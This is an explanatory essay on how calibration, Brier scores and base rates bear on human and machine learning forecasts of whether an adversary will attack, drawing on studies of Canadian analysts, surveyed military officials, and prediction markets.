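# Calibration and overconfidence when machine learning systems estimate adversary intentions

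## Intentions, probabilities and calibration

A government that fears a hostile neighbour wants to know, for example, whether that neighbour will attack within the next 30 days. Intelligence analysts have traditionally answered such questions, mostly in words. Machine learning systems, which learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, can now answer them with a number. This number, called an intention estimate, is the probability that an opponent has chosen, or will choose, a stated action within a stated time. How much anyone should rely on it depends largely on the system's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen.

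The question about A and B combines capability, intention and outcome. Capability is what A's forces could do, and satellites can show a good deal of it. Intention is what A's leaders have decided or will decide, which only a few people may know and which may not be settled yet. The outcome is whether the attack comes by day 30. These can easily diverge. A may mass an army purely to extract a concession, or its leaders may decide on war on day 5 and drop the idea on day 20, after B mobilises. Only the outcome leaves a record that somebody can check later. Scoring therefore compares probabilities with outcomes and uses the outcome as a proxy for intention, even though the record is the same whether A was deterred or never meant to attack.

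Real forecasts can blur the difference between deciding to attack and attacking. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, quote one that gave a probability of 1 in 10 that either of two countries would "make a strategic decision to launch an offensive war" within six months. Read literally, the forecast is about a decision, which a government could make a year before acting on it, but in practice a scorer checks whether a war began. Outcomes also need careful wording. About 20% of the numerical forecasts in that study had ambiguous outcomes, typically because the analysts had not defined the event clearly enough. For A and B, someone has to settle beforehand whether an artillery exchange or a raid by a militia that A pays counts as an attack.

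### The systems, and the governments that acknowledge using them

Several kinds of system could take on the question. The oldest is the indicator model, which tracks measurable signs that experts chose in advance and issues a warning when enough of them change. The German Foreign Office has one in its PREVIEW programme. *KI in der Krisenfrüherkennung* (Mangelsdorf, 2020), the ministry's slides on AI in crisis early warning, gives the core mandate as to use indicators to identify early the political, economic and social developments that could turn conflicts violent within states and societies. That mandate covers civil war and unrest but not an attack by A on B.

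A statistical conflict model estimates from past conflicts how strongly each condition has been associated with later violence, then uses present conditions to calculate a probability. Such models need many past cases, which are easier to find for unrest than for invasions. Official bodies are nonetheless interested in them. CCEW (2025), the report of an early-warning symposium in Germany that the Foreign Office co-organised, cites statistical work on conflict risk alongside newer methods for analysing text. The EU's conflict early warning system combines forecasts from public data with intelligence assessments, according to EUISS (2024), a brief from the EU's security studies institute.

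The newest candidate is a language model with search. A language model is a machine learning system trained on text, and a user can ask it for a forecast in words or numbers. With a search tool, it can read that morning's news about A and B before it answers. Much of its appeal to an intelligence agency is that it will take almost any question, including ones for which nobody has assembled a data set. But its ability to produce a percentage easily is not evidence that the percentage is meaningful.

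The United States has said the most in public about using AI in intelligence work. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told an audience in April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Ellis promised analysts software that would draft key judgments and check drafts against the agency's standards, but said it would not "do the thinking". Drafting key judgments is hard to separate from thinking, because a key judgment is usually the sentence that states the probability. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that the CIA and Britain's MI6 were already using AI in 2024. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), the CIA's director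 spoke of the agency's "widespread adoption of AI" but insisted that good intelligence will always need human judgement. The Department of War lists Project Grant under "Intelligence" and says it is meant to move deterrence away from "static postures and speculation". That might describe a model of an opponent's choices, but it could also mean something else.

In their foreword to the report by Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, GCHQ's director and the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee wrote that AI "is not new" to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, or to the intelligence assessment community. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned the report, and the UK government promised in *AI will be key to future national security decision making* to consider its findings. The findings come from interviews, focus groups and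 an exercise in which 16 senior officials worked through a fictitious scenario with AI-derived intelligence. Decision-makers generally had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to determine causes. An adversary's intention is a cause, such as the reason for a troop movement, so inferring it depends on the ability they trusted less.

These acknowledgements are about assessment and warning in general. Neither Ellis nor Ratcliffe nor the two British officials said that ministers already receive machine-generated estimates of how likely it is that a particular government has decided on war.

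### What makes a probability good

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. If an adversary attacks after a system estimated a 10% chance of attack, the estimate may still have been sound, because about one in ten such estimates should be followed by an attack. Checking whether that holds requires many 10% forecasts.

Miscalibrated probabilities can be overconfident or underconfident. Overconfident probabilities are closer to 0% or 100% than the outcomes justify, such as 95% for events that happen three times in four. Underconfident ones are too close to 50%, such as 60% for events that happen nearly nine times in ten. Mandel and Barnes argue that overconfidence is usually the more serious problem in intelligence, because overconfident reports contain more error than their readers have reason to expect, while underconfident analysts separate likely from unlikely events better than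 their stated probabilities suggest.

Discrimination, which is distinct from calibration, is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the rate of correct warnings against the rate of false ones at every possible warning threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen event received a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-event, counting ties as half. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an area of 1 means perfect discrimination. The area does not measure calibration, so halving every probability would change what the forecasts mean but leave the area unchanged.

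The Brier score catches both qualities in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f the stated probability and o the outcome. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. Mandel and Barnes use a standard way of splitting the score:

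Brier score = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration error

The outcome variance is b × (1 − b), where b is the base rate, the frequency of this kind of event before any evidence about the present case is considered. It measures how uncertain the outcomes were, and the forecaster cannot affect it. To calculate the other terms, the scorer groups the forecasts by stated probability. Discrimination is the squared difference between each group's event frequency and the base rate, averaged over all forecasts. Calibration error is the squared difference between each group's stated probability and its event frequency, averaged in the same way.

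Suppose a model estimates the probability of an attack within 30 days in each of ten invented crises. It assigns 10% to five of them and 80% to the other five, and attacks follow in four of the ten.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Attacks | Observed frequency | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 20% | (4 × 0.01) + (1 × 0.81) = 0.85 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | (3 × 0.04) + (2 × 0.64) = 1.40 |

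The squared errors add up to 2.25, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.225. This score equals the outcome variance minus discrimination plus calibration error. The base rate is 4 in 10, so the outcome variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The observed frequencies of 20% and 60% each lie 0.2 from the base rate, so discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04. The calibration error is half of (0.1 − 0.2)² plus half of (0.8 − 0.6)², or 0.005 + 0.02 = 0.025. Combining the three terms gives 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.025 = 0.225.

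This model is overconfident at both ends. If it had assigned probabilities of 20% and 60% to the same two groups of crises, its calibration error would have been zero and its score would have dropped to 0.20. At 30% and 50%, it would have been underconfident, with a score of 0.21. The discrimination term is 0.04 and the area under the ROC curve is about 0.71 in all three cases, because these changes in probability don't improve how the model sorts the crises. Better sorting would require better evidence or better reasoning about A and B.

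A forecaster who ignores the evidence and says 40% in all ten crises has a calibration error of zero, because the forecasts form one group whose event frequency equals the stated probability. Discrimination is also zero, because that frequency is the base rate, so the forecaster's score equals the outcome variance, 0.24. No government could use these forecasts, because they give the same probability in the week before an invasion as in a quiet spring. The overconfident model still scores slightly better, despite its flawed calibration.

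The comparison gives the base-rate forecaster an unrealistic advantage, because the 40% figure came from outcomes that nobody knew in advance. A real forecaster has to estimate the base rate from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the present one, and people can disagree about which cases belong. For example, the class could include all crises between neighbours since 1945, or only those in which one side had mobilised. This choice can change the base rate substantially before anyone has looked at evidence about the present case, such as satellite images. Outcome variance also differs between sets of questions, so a Brier score of 0.1 on one set may reflect less skill than 0.2 on a harder one.

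Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe, which matters to anyone who trains or selects them. If a forecaster believes that an attack has probability p and states f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is smallest when f equals p. Other reasonable-sounding rules lack this property. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, challenge the popular idea that an analyst should have a good "batting average". They imagine an analyst in spring 2012 who thinks it 60% likely that Bashar al-Assad will still rule Syria at the end of the year. Under a rule that awards as many points as the probability placed on whatever happens, stating 60% earns 0.52 on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while stating 100% earns 0.6. The rule therefore rewards the analyst for claiming more certainty than they have. Under the Brier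 score, where lower is better, stating 60% has an expected score of 0.24 and stating 100% has 0.40.

Turning a probability into a warning also requires somebody to pick a threshold above which the government acts. The choice trades misses against false alarms, which are warnings of an attack that was not coming. With a threshold of 50%, the model in the example warns five times, catches three attacks, raises two false alarms and misses one attack. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, point out that two forecasters with identical discrimination can have very different records of misses and false alarms because one is more afraid of misses and the other of false alarms. They describe agencies that lower the threshold after a surprise and raise it again after a false alarm, without getting any better at telling the cases apart. A model's threshold can shift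 in the same way, and the resulting change in the number of attacks it catches is not evidence that the model has improved.

### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Intelligence agencies distinguish likelihood, the probability that a statement is true, from analytic confidence, the soundness of the basis for that probability. A forecaster who labels every report "low confidence" can still be overconfident in the scoring sense.

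Friedman and Zeckhauser note that an analyst should be highly confident that a coin has a one in two chance of landing heads. The outcome is as uncertain as it could be, but the basis for the estimate is excellent. High confidence in this sense implies that the estimate will change little when new information arrives, such as a close look at the coin. Two estimates might both put the chance that A will attack at 30%, one based on years of reporting from several well-placed sources and the other on a single defector and some blurred imagery. A minister who has the first estimate has little to gain by waiting. With the second, another day of collection could move the figure to 5% or 80%, so waiting may be better than acting at once.

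American and British intelligence rules both separate confidence from likelihood. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) tells analysts to add a separate confidence rating of high, moderate or low, based on the information they had, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is.

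The American rule followed years of confusion between probability and confidence. A 2007 US estimate on Iran's nuclear programme defined both terms correctly on its opening pages but then, by Friedman and Zeckhauser's count, used "confidence" 19 times in its key judgments to convey how probable something was. It never gave both a probability and a confidence level for the same judgment. When it stated with "moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme, readers could not tell whether the chance of a restart was nearer 20% or 60%.

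NIU (2024), a US National Intelligence University paper based on information up to 2019, finds that the agencies never settled what confidence levels mean and that the 2015 rule requiring separate sentences did not end the confusion. One difficulty is that the same evidence informs both probability and confidence. The paper suggests that an analyst could plausibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia and hold that view with moderate confidence. But it would be nonsense to write, with low confidence, that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, because poor evidence cannot justify near-certainty. The objection is fair, but it applies mainly to probabilities near 0% or 100%. Many crisis estimates fall well between those extremes, and there a 30% estimate based on strong evidence still means something different to a decision-maker than one based on weak evidence.

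A machine learning system that answers "30%" gives only a likelihood, with no level of confidence in that estimate. Scoring rules such as the Brier score test only the likelihood. Nobody can mark "moderate confidence" right or wrong against an outcome, but an agency could at least check whether its low-confidence estimates change more than the others when new evidence arrives.

### Words in place of numbers

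Most intelligence estimates cannot be scored as written because they contain no numerical probabilities. Friedman and Zeckhauser reviewed 379 declassified US National Intelligence Estimates from 1964 to 1994 and found that only 16 (4%) expressed any probability in figures. According to a CIA history, the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976. NIU adds that the scheme paired the percentages with letters for confidence in the sources, and that the agency later dropped it.

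In *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami (2018) reports Canadian analysts' reasons for being reluctant to use numerical probabilities: the numbers are hard to work out for such events, they suggest false precision, and managers could use them to grade analysts. The last reason also supports using numbers, because they make it possible to check analysts' accuracy. As a compromise, the United States and the United Kingdom each use a fixed list of words, with a range of percentages assigned to each word.

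| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
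| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The lists help, but they do not agree. An attack with a probability of 42% is "unlikely" on the US list and a "realistic possibility" on the UK list, and decision-makers would probably respond differently to those phrases. The US "unlikely" band also runs from one chance in five to nearly one in two. At the bottom of the scale, where estimates of a surprise attack will often lie, 1% and 5% share a label although the second risk is five times the first.

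Friedman, Baker and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much accuracy is lost when forecasts are rounded to such bands. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts from a tournament on world events sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, rounded them to match the vocabularies in common use, and scored them again. Rounding to the seven official bands consistently made the forecasts less accurate for a broad range of forecasters, because the finer distinctions in the original numbers carried real information. A model that reports 3% should therefore keep reporting 3%, whatever phrase an analyst puts beside it.

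Words convey probability less reliably when there is no agreed list of what they mean. In a survey published by the CIA, researchers asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what such terms meant. The answers agreed reasonably well on "likely" and "probable" but not at all on "possible".

The best-known case of a vague phrase misleading a decision-maker is the American plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro, which failed at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. As Friedman and colleagues retell it, President Kennedy had asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to evaluate the plan. They privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but their report said it had "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, took this to mean "not too good". Kennedy read it as favourable odds, and afterwards resented that the military had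 not made its doubts clearer. In 1977 Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures.

*Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, as printed in the official series *Foreign Relations of the United States*, gives no figure in its conclusions; the 30% comes from a book that Peter Wyden published in 1979. The Chiefs were judging an earlier version of the plan, with a landing near the port of Trinidad, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*. They said "ultimate success" would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces, and added that the operation could contribute to Castro's eventual overthrow even if it fell short at first. A hurried reader could easily miss those conditions, and a plain "30%" would have been much harder to misread. It would still have been difficult to score, because the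 Chiefs never specified what would count as success or by what date.

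## How accurate human intelligence forecasts are

Few intelligence organisations measure the accuracy of their own forecasts, so the evidence comes from a handful of studies, and the two largest had opposite results. Mandel and Barnes found that a group of Canadian analysts forecast very well but were somewhat underconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found that most of the national security officials he surveyed were so overconfident that they would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. A government that wants to compare a machine's estimates of intentions with those of its own analysts needs to know which result is closer to its own situation.

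### A Canadian unit that kept score

The Canadian record comes from the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes strategic assessments for senior officials across the government. Between March 2005 and December 2011, 15 analysts in its Middle East and Africa division gave their forecasts numerical probabilities, chosen from nine values between 0/10 and 10/10. Managers reviewed each forecast, normally after other experts and officials had commented, so the probabilities reflect the organisation's view more than any one analyst's. They appeared only in internal versions of the reports, so readers elsewhere in government saw the forecasts only in words.

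Mandel and Barnes began with 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. The others explained events or took the form "if X happens, Y is likely". Analysts had assigned numerical probabilities to 1,943 of the forecasts, and two experts from outside the division could clearly determine the outcomes of 1,562 of these. When both experts coded the same 50 forecasts, they agreed on 90% of them. The researchers then removed 48 forecasts, mostly because teams rather than individual analysts had made them. That left 1,514, or about two-thirds of the unconditional forecasts.

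Of these, 94% were on the right side of 50%. The Brier score was 0.074, which splits into the three terms introduced earlier:

0.240 (outcome variance) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.016 (calibration error) = 0.074

The analysts' discrimination accounted for 76% of the outcome variance, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The overall area under the ROC curve was 0.94. It was 0.951 for senior analysts, who wrote about two-thirds of the forecasts, and 0.909 for junior analysts, so experience helped here, although it had made no difference among Tetlock's experts.

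The outcome variance, b × (1 − b), is 0.240, so the base rate b is either 0.4 or 0.6, and the events in this set happened close to half the time. This is partly because of how the forecasts were worded. For example, "President X will not be elected" counts as a forecast in its own right, and it restates an unlikely event as a likely one. Some of the forecasts did concern rare events, including the one quoted earlier about a decision to launch an offensive war. But a good score across all the forecasts is weak evidence that these analysts could identify the few crises that end in invasion.

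Where the analysts' probabilities were off, they were mostly too close to 50%, by about 8 percentage points on average. The analysts made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, and they were usually on the correct side of 50% but not far enough from it. The median gap was about 11 points for forecasts that the coders rated as harder and 4 points for easier ones. It was also wider for forecasts that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes interpret this as a professional norm of caution, which would be strongest where a question is difficult and a mistake would have serious consequences.

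The analysts' average stated probability was within one percentage point of the base rate, so they did not lean towards predicting that events would happen.

In *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) reviewed roughly a decade of this Canadian work and analysed its data further. They again found high accuracy and significant underconfidence, whether or not the analysts had assigned numbers to their forecasts. They also found that forecasts are substantially less accurate when readers interpret the verbal terms for themselves, as Kennedy did with "a fair chance".

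### Correcting the forecasts afterwards

Steady underconfidence is fairly easy to correct, because nobody has to ask the analysts for anything new. Mandel and Barnes put each stated probability f through a formula that makes it more extreme:

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

Here t is the corrected probability, which the formula calculates by raising the odds of the original forecast to the power a. When a is 1 nothing changes, and when it is larger every forecast moves away from 50%. The researchers tried values from 1 to 3 and got the best calibration at 2.2. At that setting, a forecast of 75% (odds of 3 to 1) becomes about 92% (roughly 11 to 1).

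The calibration error fell from 0.016 to 0.0018. Its square root, which represents the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency, fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. The Brier score improved by a smaller proportion, from 0.074 to about 0.060, because, as in the earlier example of ten crises, changing the probabilities did not affect discrimination, which stayed at 0.182. Most of the unit's accuracy came from knowledge of which events were likelier, which no formula could have supplied.

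The unit's nine-point scale does not include corrected values such as 92%, so the researchers also tried rounding each corrected forecast to the nearest value on the scale. This worked almost as well, leaving a typical gap of 4.6 percentage points.

| Analyst's forecast | After the formula (a = 2.2) | Nearest point on the unit's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 25% | 8% | 10% |
| 40% | 29% | 25% |
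| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 71% | 75% |
| 75% | 92% | 90% |
| 90% | 99.2% | 100% |

The top row should worry anyone who has to warn of an attack, because the forecast that gave 1 chance in 10 of a decision for war would be reported as 0 in 10. That change improves results on average across 1,514 forecasts on a wide range of subjects, but a minister would read that a war the analysts thought possible could not happen. Even the unrounded formula would cut the stated risk by a factor of about twelve, based on a pattern drawn largely from other kinds of event.

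Mandel and Barnes are careful about applying the method elsewhere. They chose the setting of 2.2 using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, and a correction fitted to one set of forecasts can fail on the next. They advise other intelligence organisations against making their forecasts more extreme before studying their own records. They also point out that regular readers may have learned to allow for a source's caution by treating its forecasts as more extreme than stated. If the source then corrected its forecasts without announcing it, these readers would correct them a second time.

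### Officials answering from intuition

Friedman collected far more data from a much wider group. Between 2015 and 2023 he surveyed 1,894 officials at four institutions that train officers and civilians for senior posts: the US National War College, NATO's defence college, the Canadian Forces College and Norway's school for defence intelligence. About three-quarters were serving military personnel, and they came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. He asked each official to estimate the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, and collected 63,130 judgments in all.

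Only 2,546 of these were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Nearly all the others concerned facts that respondents could have looked up but had been told not to, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Intelligence analysts also have to estimate the chance that something is already true, such as whether another country's leaders have decided to attack.

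Where officials gave a percentage, their numbers bore only a loose relation to the truth:

| Stated probability | Share of statements that were true |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 62% |

When officials answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%, and 68% of participants did worse than that. The officials did know something, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often. But their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge, and Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better by moving every answer towards 50%.

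The officials were overconfident in all nineteen cohorts, civilians as well as soldiers. A random subset answered in standard American terms such as "likely" and "almost certain", in case percentages were confusing them, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. Overconfidence was greater for forecasts than for facts, although Friedman notes that the forecasting questions may have been harder. When 775 people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks took the same survey as one War College cohort, they were about as overconfident as the officials.

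The officials also leaned towards false positives, meaning that they tended to believe false statements. In the table, statements they rated 90% likely were true 33 points less often than that, while statements they rated 10% likely were true 22 points more often. The phrasing of the questions could have caused this, so Friedman ran an experiment. Half of a group might be asked whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half whether ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two groups' average answers should add up to at most 100%. Across 280 such questions, the total averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% for 244 questions.

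People seem to think of reasons why a statement might be true more easily than reasons why it might be false. Anyone who asks "How likely is A to attack?" may therefore get a higher number than the evidence supports. Friedman's remedy is to make analysts divide their probability among several possibilities, which for A and B might be an attack, a blockade, a bluff and an exercise that ends on schedule. Asking one group for the chance of an attack and another for the chance of no attack would be a simple way to measure this bias.

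The most encouraging result is that brief training improved officials' scores. Before starting the survey, 689 officials spent an average of two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. The text included a graph of those groups' calibration and advised that almost everyone would have done better with less certainty. These officials scored 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 who did not see it. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it appeared among both soldiers and civilians.

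A score of 0.274 is still worse than answering 50% to every question. Friedman estimates that 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. The officials did not get much better at telling true statements from false ones, and because each took only one survey, nobody knows whether the caution lasted. This kind of training also depends on people being overconfident to begin with. The same advice would probably have made the Canadian analysts' forecasts worse.

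### American estimates, tournaments and markets

Friedman summarises two smaller studies of American intelligence reports, and their results fall between these extremes. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' most authoritative joint reports. These judgments were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Of the studies here, Miller's subject is the closest to an adversary's intentions, because whether a country builds a bomb depends heavily on its government's decisions. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner looked at 99 forecasts by US analysts on a range of subjects and found overconfidence in some areas, underconfidence in others and poor calibration overall.

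Stastny and Lehner also found that the reports were less accurate than a prediction market that the US intelligence agencies ran for their own staff. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that pays $1 and trades at 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%.

This comparison is difficult because market prices are numbers and the reports were in words. To score the reports, the researchers had to rely on readers' judgments of the probability each passage conveyed. If a reader took "likely" to mean 60% when the analyst meant 80%, the researchers scored the report as a 60% forecast. Mandel and Irwin's finding about readers' interpretations suggests that this error could be substantial. The result is still informative about what policymakers get from a written report, since they also have to interpret the words, but it is much weaker evidence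 that the analysts knew less than the traders.

The market also differed from the reports in other ways. Traders could express small differences in probability and did not have to defend a published judgment to a sceptical minister. Even if the gap in accuracy is real, the trading itself may not have caused it.

Experiments in the Good Judgment Project support that doubt. The project recruited more than 2,000 volunteers for the intelligence-sponsored tournament mentioned earlier. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes how its researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to trade in markets and others to answer polls. Those in the polls stated probabilities, updated them whenever they liked and learned their scores soon after each question closed. The best polls, when combined with the best statistical methods for merging answers, were often at least as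 accurate as the markets.

The project is best known for its superforecasters, the small group who were consistently among the most accurate. People still use them as a standard for measuring AI, but the margin is now small. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best AI systems by an insignificant margin.

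Accounts differ on how well calibrated the project's ordinary members were. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic* describes their calibration as exceptionally high. Friedman calls them moderately overconfident, because events they considered 95% likely happened about 85% of the time. Both descriptions are defensible. The 10-point gap is small compared with the 33-point gap for the officials he studied at the same stated probability, but it still means that these events failed to happen three times as often as the forecasters expected.

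In October 2026, a team led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University published by far the largest body of evidence, an analysis of about a million resolved questions from the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold and the forecasting site Metaculus. Overall, events that the crowd rated at a given percentage happened about that often. Forecasts this well calibrated can still improve in discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't, although the economist Tabarrok (2026) wrote of the result in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, "Can't beat that." The team's preprint, *The knowability of the future*, reports that calibration emerges early, while information is still scarce. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), an Israeli news report in Russian, most of the later gain in accuracy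 comes from better discrimination. So weeks before a possible attack, a crowd's probabilities may be well calibrated on average without separating the dangerous cases from the harmless ones very well.

The overall result was good, but NEWSru.co.il reports that the platforms overestimated the probability of events connected with military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the probability of those connected with elections. Overestimating an event's probability is different from being overconfident. If a crowd gives each of a set of possible attacks a 20% chance and 12% of them happen, the crowd has overestimated the danger but is underconfident, because its forecast is too close to 50%. Someone told only that forecasters are "overconfident about war" might raise the 20% towards 50% when it should be lowered.

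### Why the results conflict

Suppose an analyst tells a minister that an attack is 90% likely. Friedman advises officials to treat such judgments, their own and other people's, as closer to 60%, while the Canadian correction would raise the same 90% to nearly 100%. To choose between them, the minister needs some idea of why the two groups differ.

Part of the reason is that the Canadians knew much more about their questions. They were specialists, normally with postgraduate degrees, writing about regions they followed for a living, while Friedman's officials assessed dozens of statements about military, economic and political affairs around the world. The more forecasters know, the more extreme their probabilities can justifiably be. Analysts are underconfident if the events they rate at 75% happen 90% of the time. For people who know less, events rated at 75% may happen only 55% of the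 time, even if both groups have the same temperament and the same habit of saying 75% when they feel fairly sure.

The Canadian analysts also chose, at least partly, what to forecast. An analyst writing a report can leave out a question that seems impossible to answer, or phrase it so that it can be answered, whereas Friedman's respondents had to put a number on every statement he gave them. This freedom very likely improved the Canadian scores.

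The Canadian forecasts may have been underconfident because the questions were easy, since psychologists have often found that people are overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Mandel and Barnes reject this explanation because the harder forecasts in their data were more underconfident, the reverse of the usual pattern. This is a good argument that easy questions aren't the whole explanation. But "harder" meant harder than the division's other forecasts, and the area under the ROC curve was 0.913 even for that half, so those questions may not have been hard by the standards of Friedman's survey.

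The studies also differ in whether they test reviewed reports or quick answers. Friedman says his results measure intuition, the first step in a judgment that colleagues and managers may later improve. He argues that first impressions still matter because they anchor later judgments, and because leaders in a crisis often have no time for anything else. Review probably helped in Canada, but it isn't enough to prevent overconfidence. National Intelligence Estimates also go through extensive review, and Miller still found the early ones on proliferation quite overconfident. Groups sometimes correct their members' errors and sometimes make them worse, especially when everyone already agrees.

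Mandel and Barnes favour accountability as the explanation. Experiments have shown that people who expect to justify their judgments to a sceptical audience become less overconfident, and the Canadian analysts had to defend theirs to managers and senior officials. The analysts' extra caution on important questions fits this explanation. Friedman's results do not contradict it, since his respondents were answering a classroom survey and risked nothing by being wrong. The proliferation estimates are again hard to explain, because the people who wrote them were accountable too. Accountable analysts may be cautious in one agency and alarmist in another, depending on which kind of mistake their managers last had to explain.

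Leaving out forecasts that nobody could score may flatter the results, since analysts may be vaguest where they are least sure. Mandel and Barnes checked how large this effect could be. About 16% of the unconditional forecasts used terms such as "could" or "might" and had no number. Treating all of these as 50% raised the Brier score from 0.074 to 0.097. In a separate check, they gave intermediate values to outcomes that were partly or wholly unclear, which produced a score of 0.090. Both scores are still very good, so vagueness does not account for the analysts' accuracy. However, counting "A might attack" as 50% is generous, because a reader could take it to mean anything from 10% to 70%.

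Specialist knowledge and the freedom to choose questions probably explain much of the conflict, and review and accountability probably added to the Canadians' caution. No study has separated these causes. To do so, a study would have to give the same analysts the same questions twice, once for an immediate answer and once for a reviewed report that they had to defend. The first half would take little effort, since Friedman needed only about twenty minutes per cohort to run a survey, process the answers and give everyone individual feedback. Every cohort told him they had never encountered such feedback before.

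## Why rare attacks defeat good forecasters

The Canadian analysts earned their good scores on events that happened close to half the time. Attacks by one state on another are far rarer, so most alarms can be false even when the detector is accurate. Suppose the chance that state A attacks state B in any month is 0.1%, or about one attack in 83 years. B has a detector that catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 5% of quiet months. When an alarm sounds, the chance of an attack is about 1.8%, though many people would put it near 90%.

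### What an alarm is worth

The easiest way to see this is to count what would happen over 100,000 such months.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months with an attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Quiet months | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms come before an attack. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

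P(attack | alarm) = (h × b) / (h × b + r × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, h is the share of attacks the detector catches, and r is the share of quiet months with a false alarm. With these numbers the result is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.04995), or about 0.018.

The alarm is still informative because it multiplies the risk of an attack almost eighteenfold. Before the alarm, the odds of an attack were 1 to 999. An alarm is 18 times as likely in a month with an attack as in a quiet month (90% against 5%), so the odds become 18 to 999. To reach even odds, an alarm would have to be 999 times as likely in a month with an attack. A detector that catches 90% of attacks would then need a false alarm rate of about 0.09%, or one false alarm in roughly 92 years. Catching more attacks barely helps, since a detector that caught all of them but kept the 5% false alarm rate would raise the chance of an attack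 after an alarm to only about 2%.

The usual measure of discrimination, the area under the ROC curve, does not reflect this problem because it stays the same however rare attacks are. It is 0.925 for B's detector, close to the Canadian analysts' 0.94. Precision, the share of alarms that turn out to be right, depends heavily on the base rate. *The Currents of Conflict* (von der Maase, 2025) used past violence alone to forecast which small squares of African territory would see fighting over 36 months. The forecasts had an area under the curve of 0.93, but their average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, was only 0.27.

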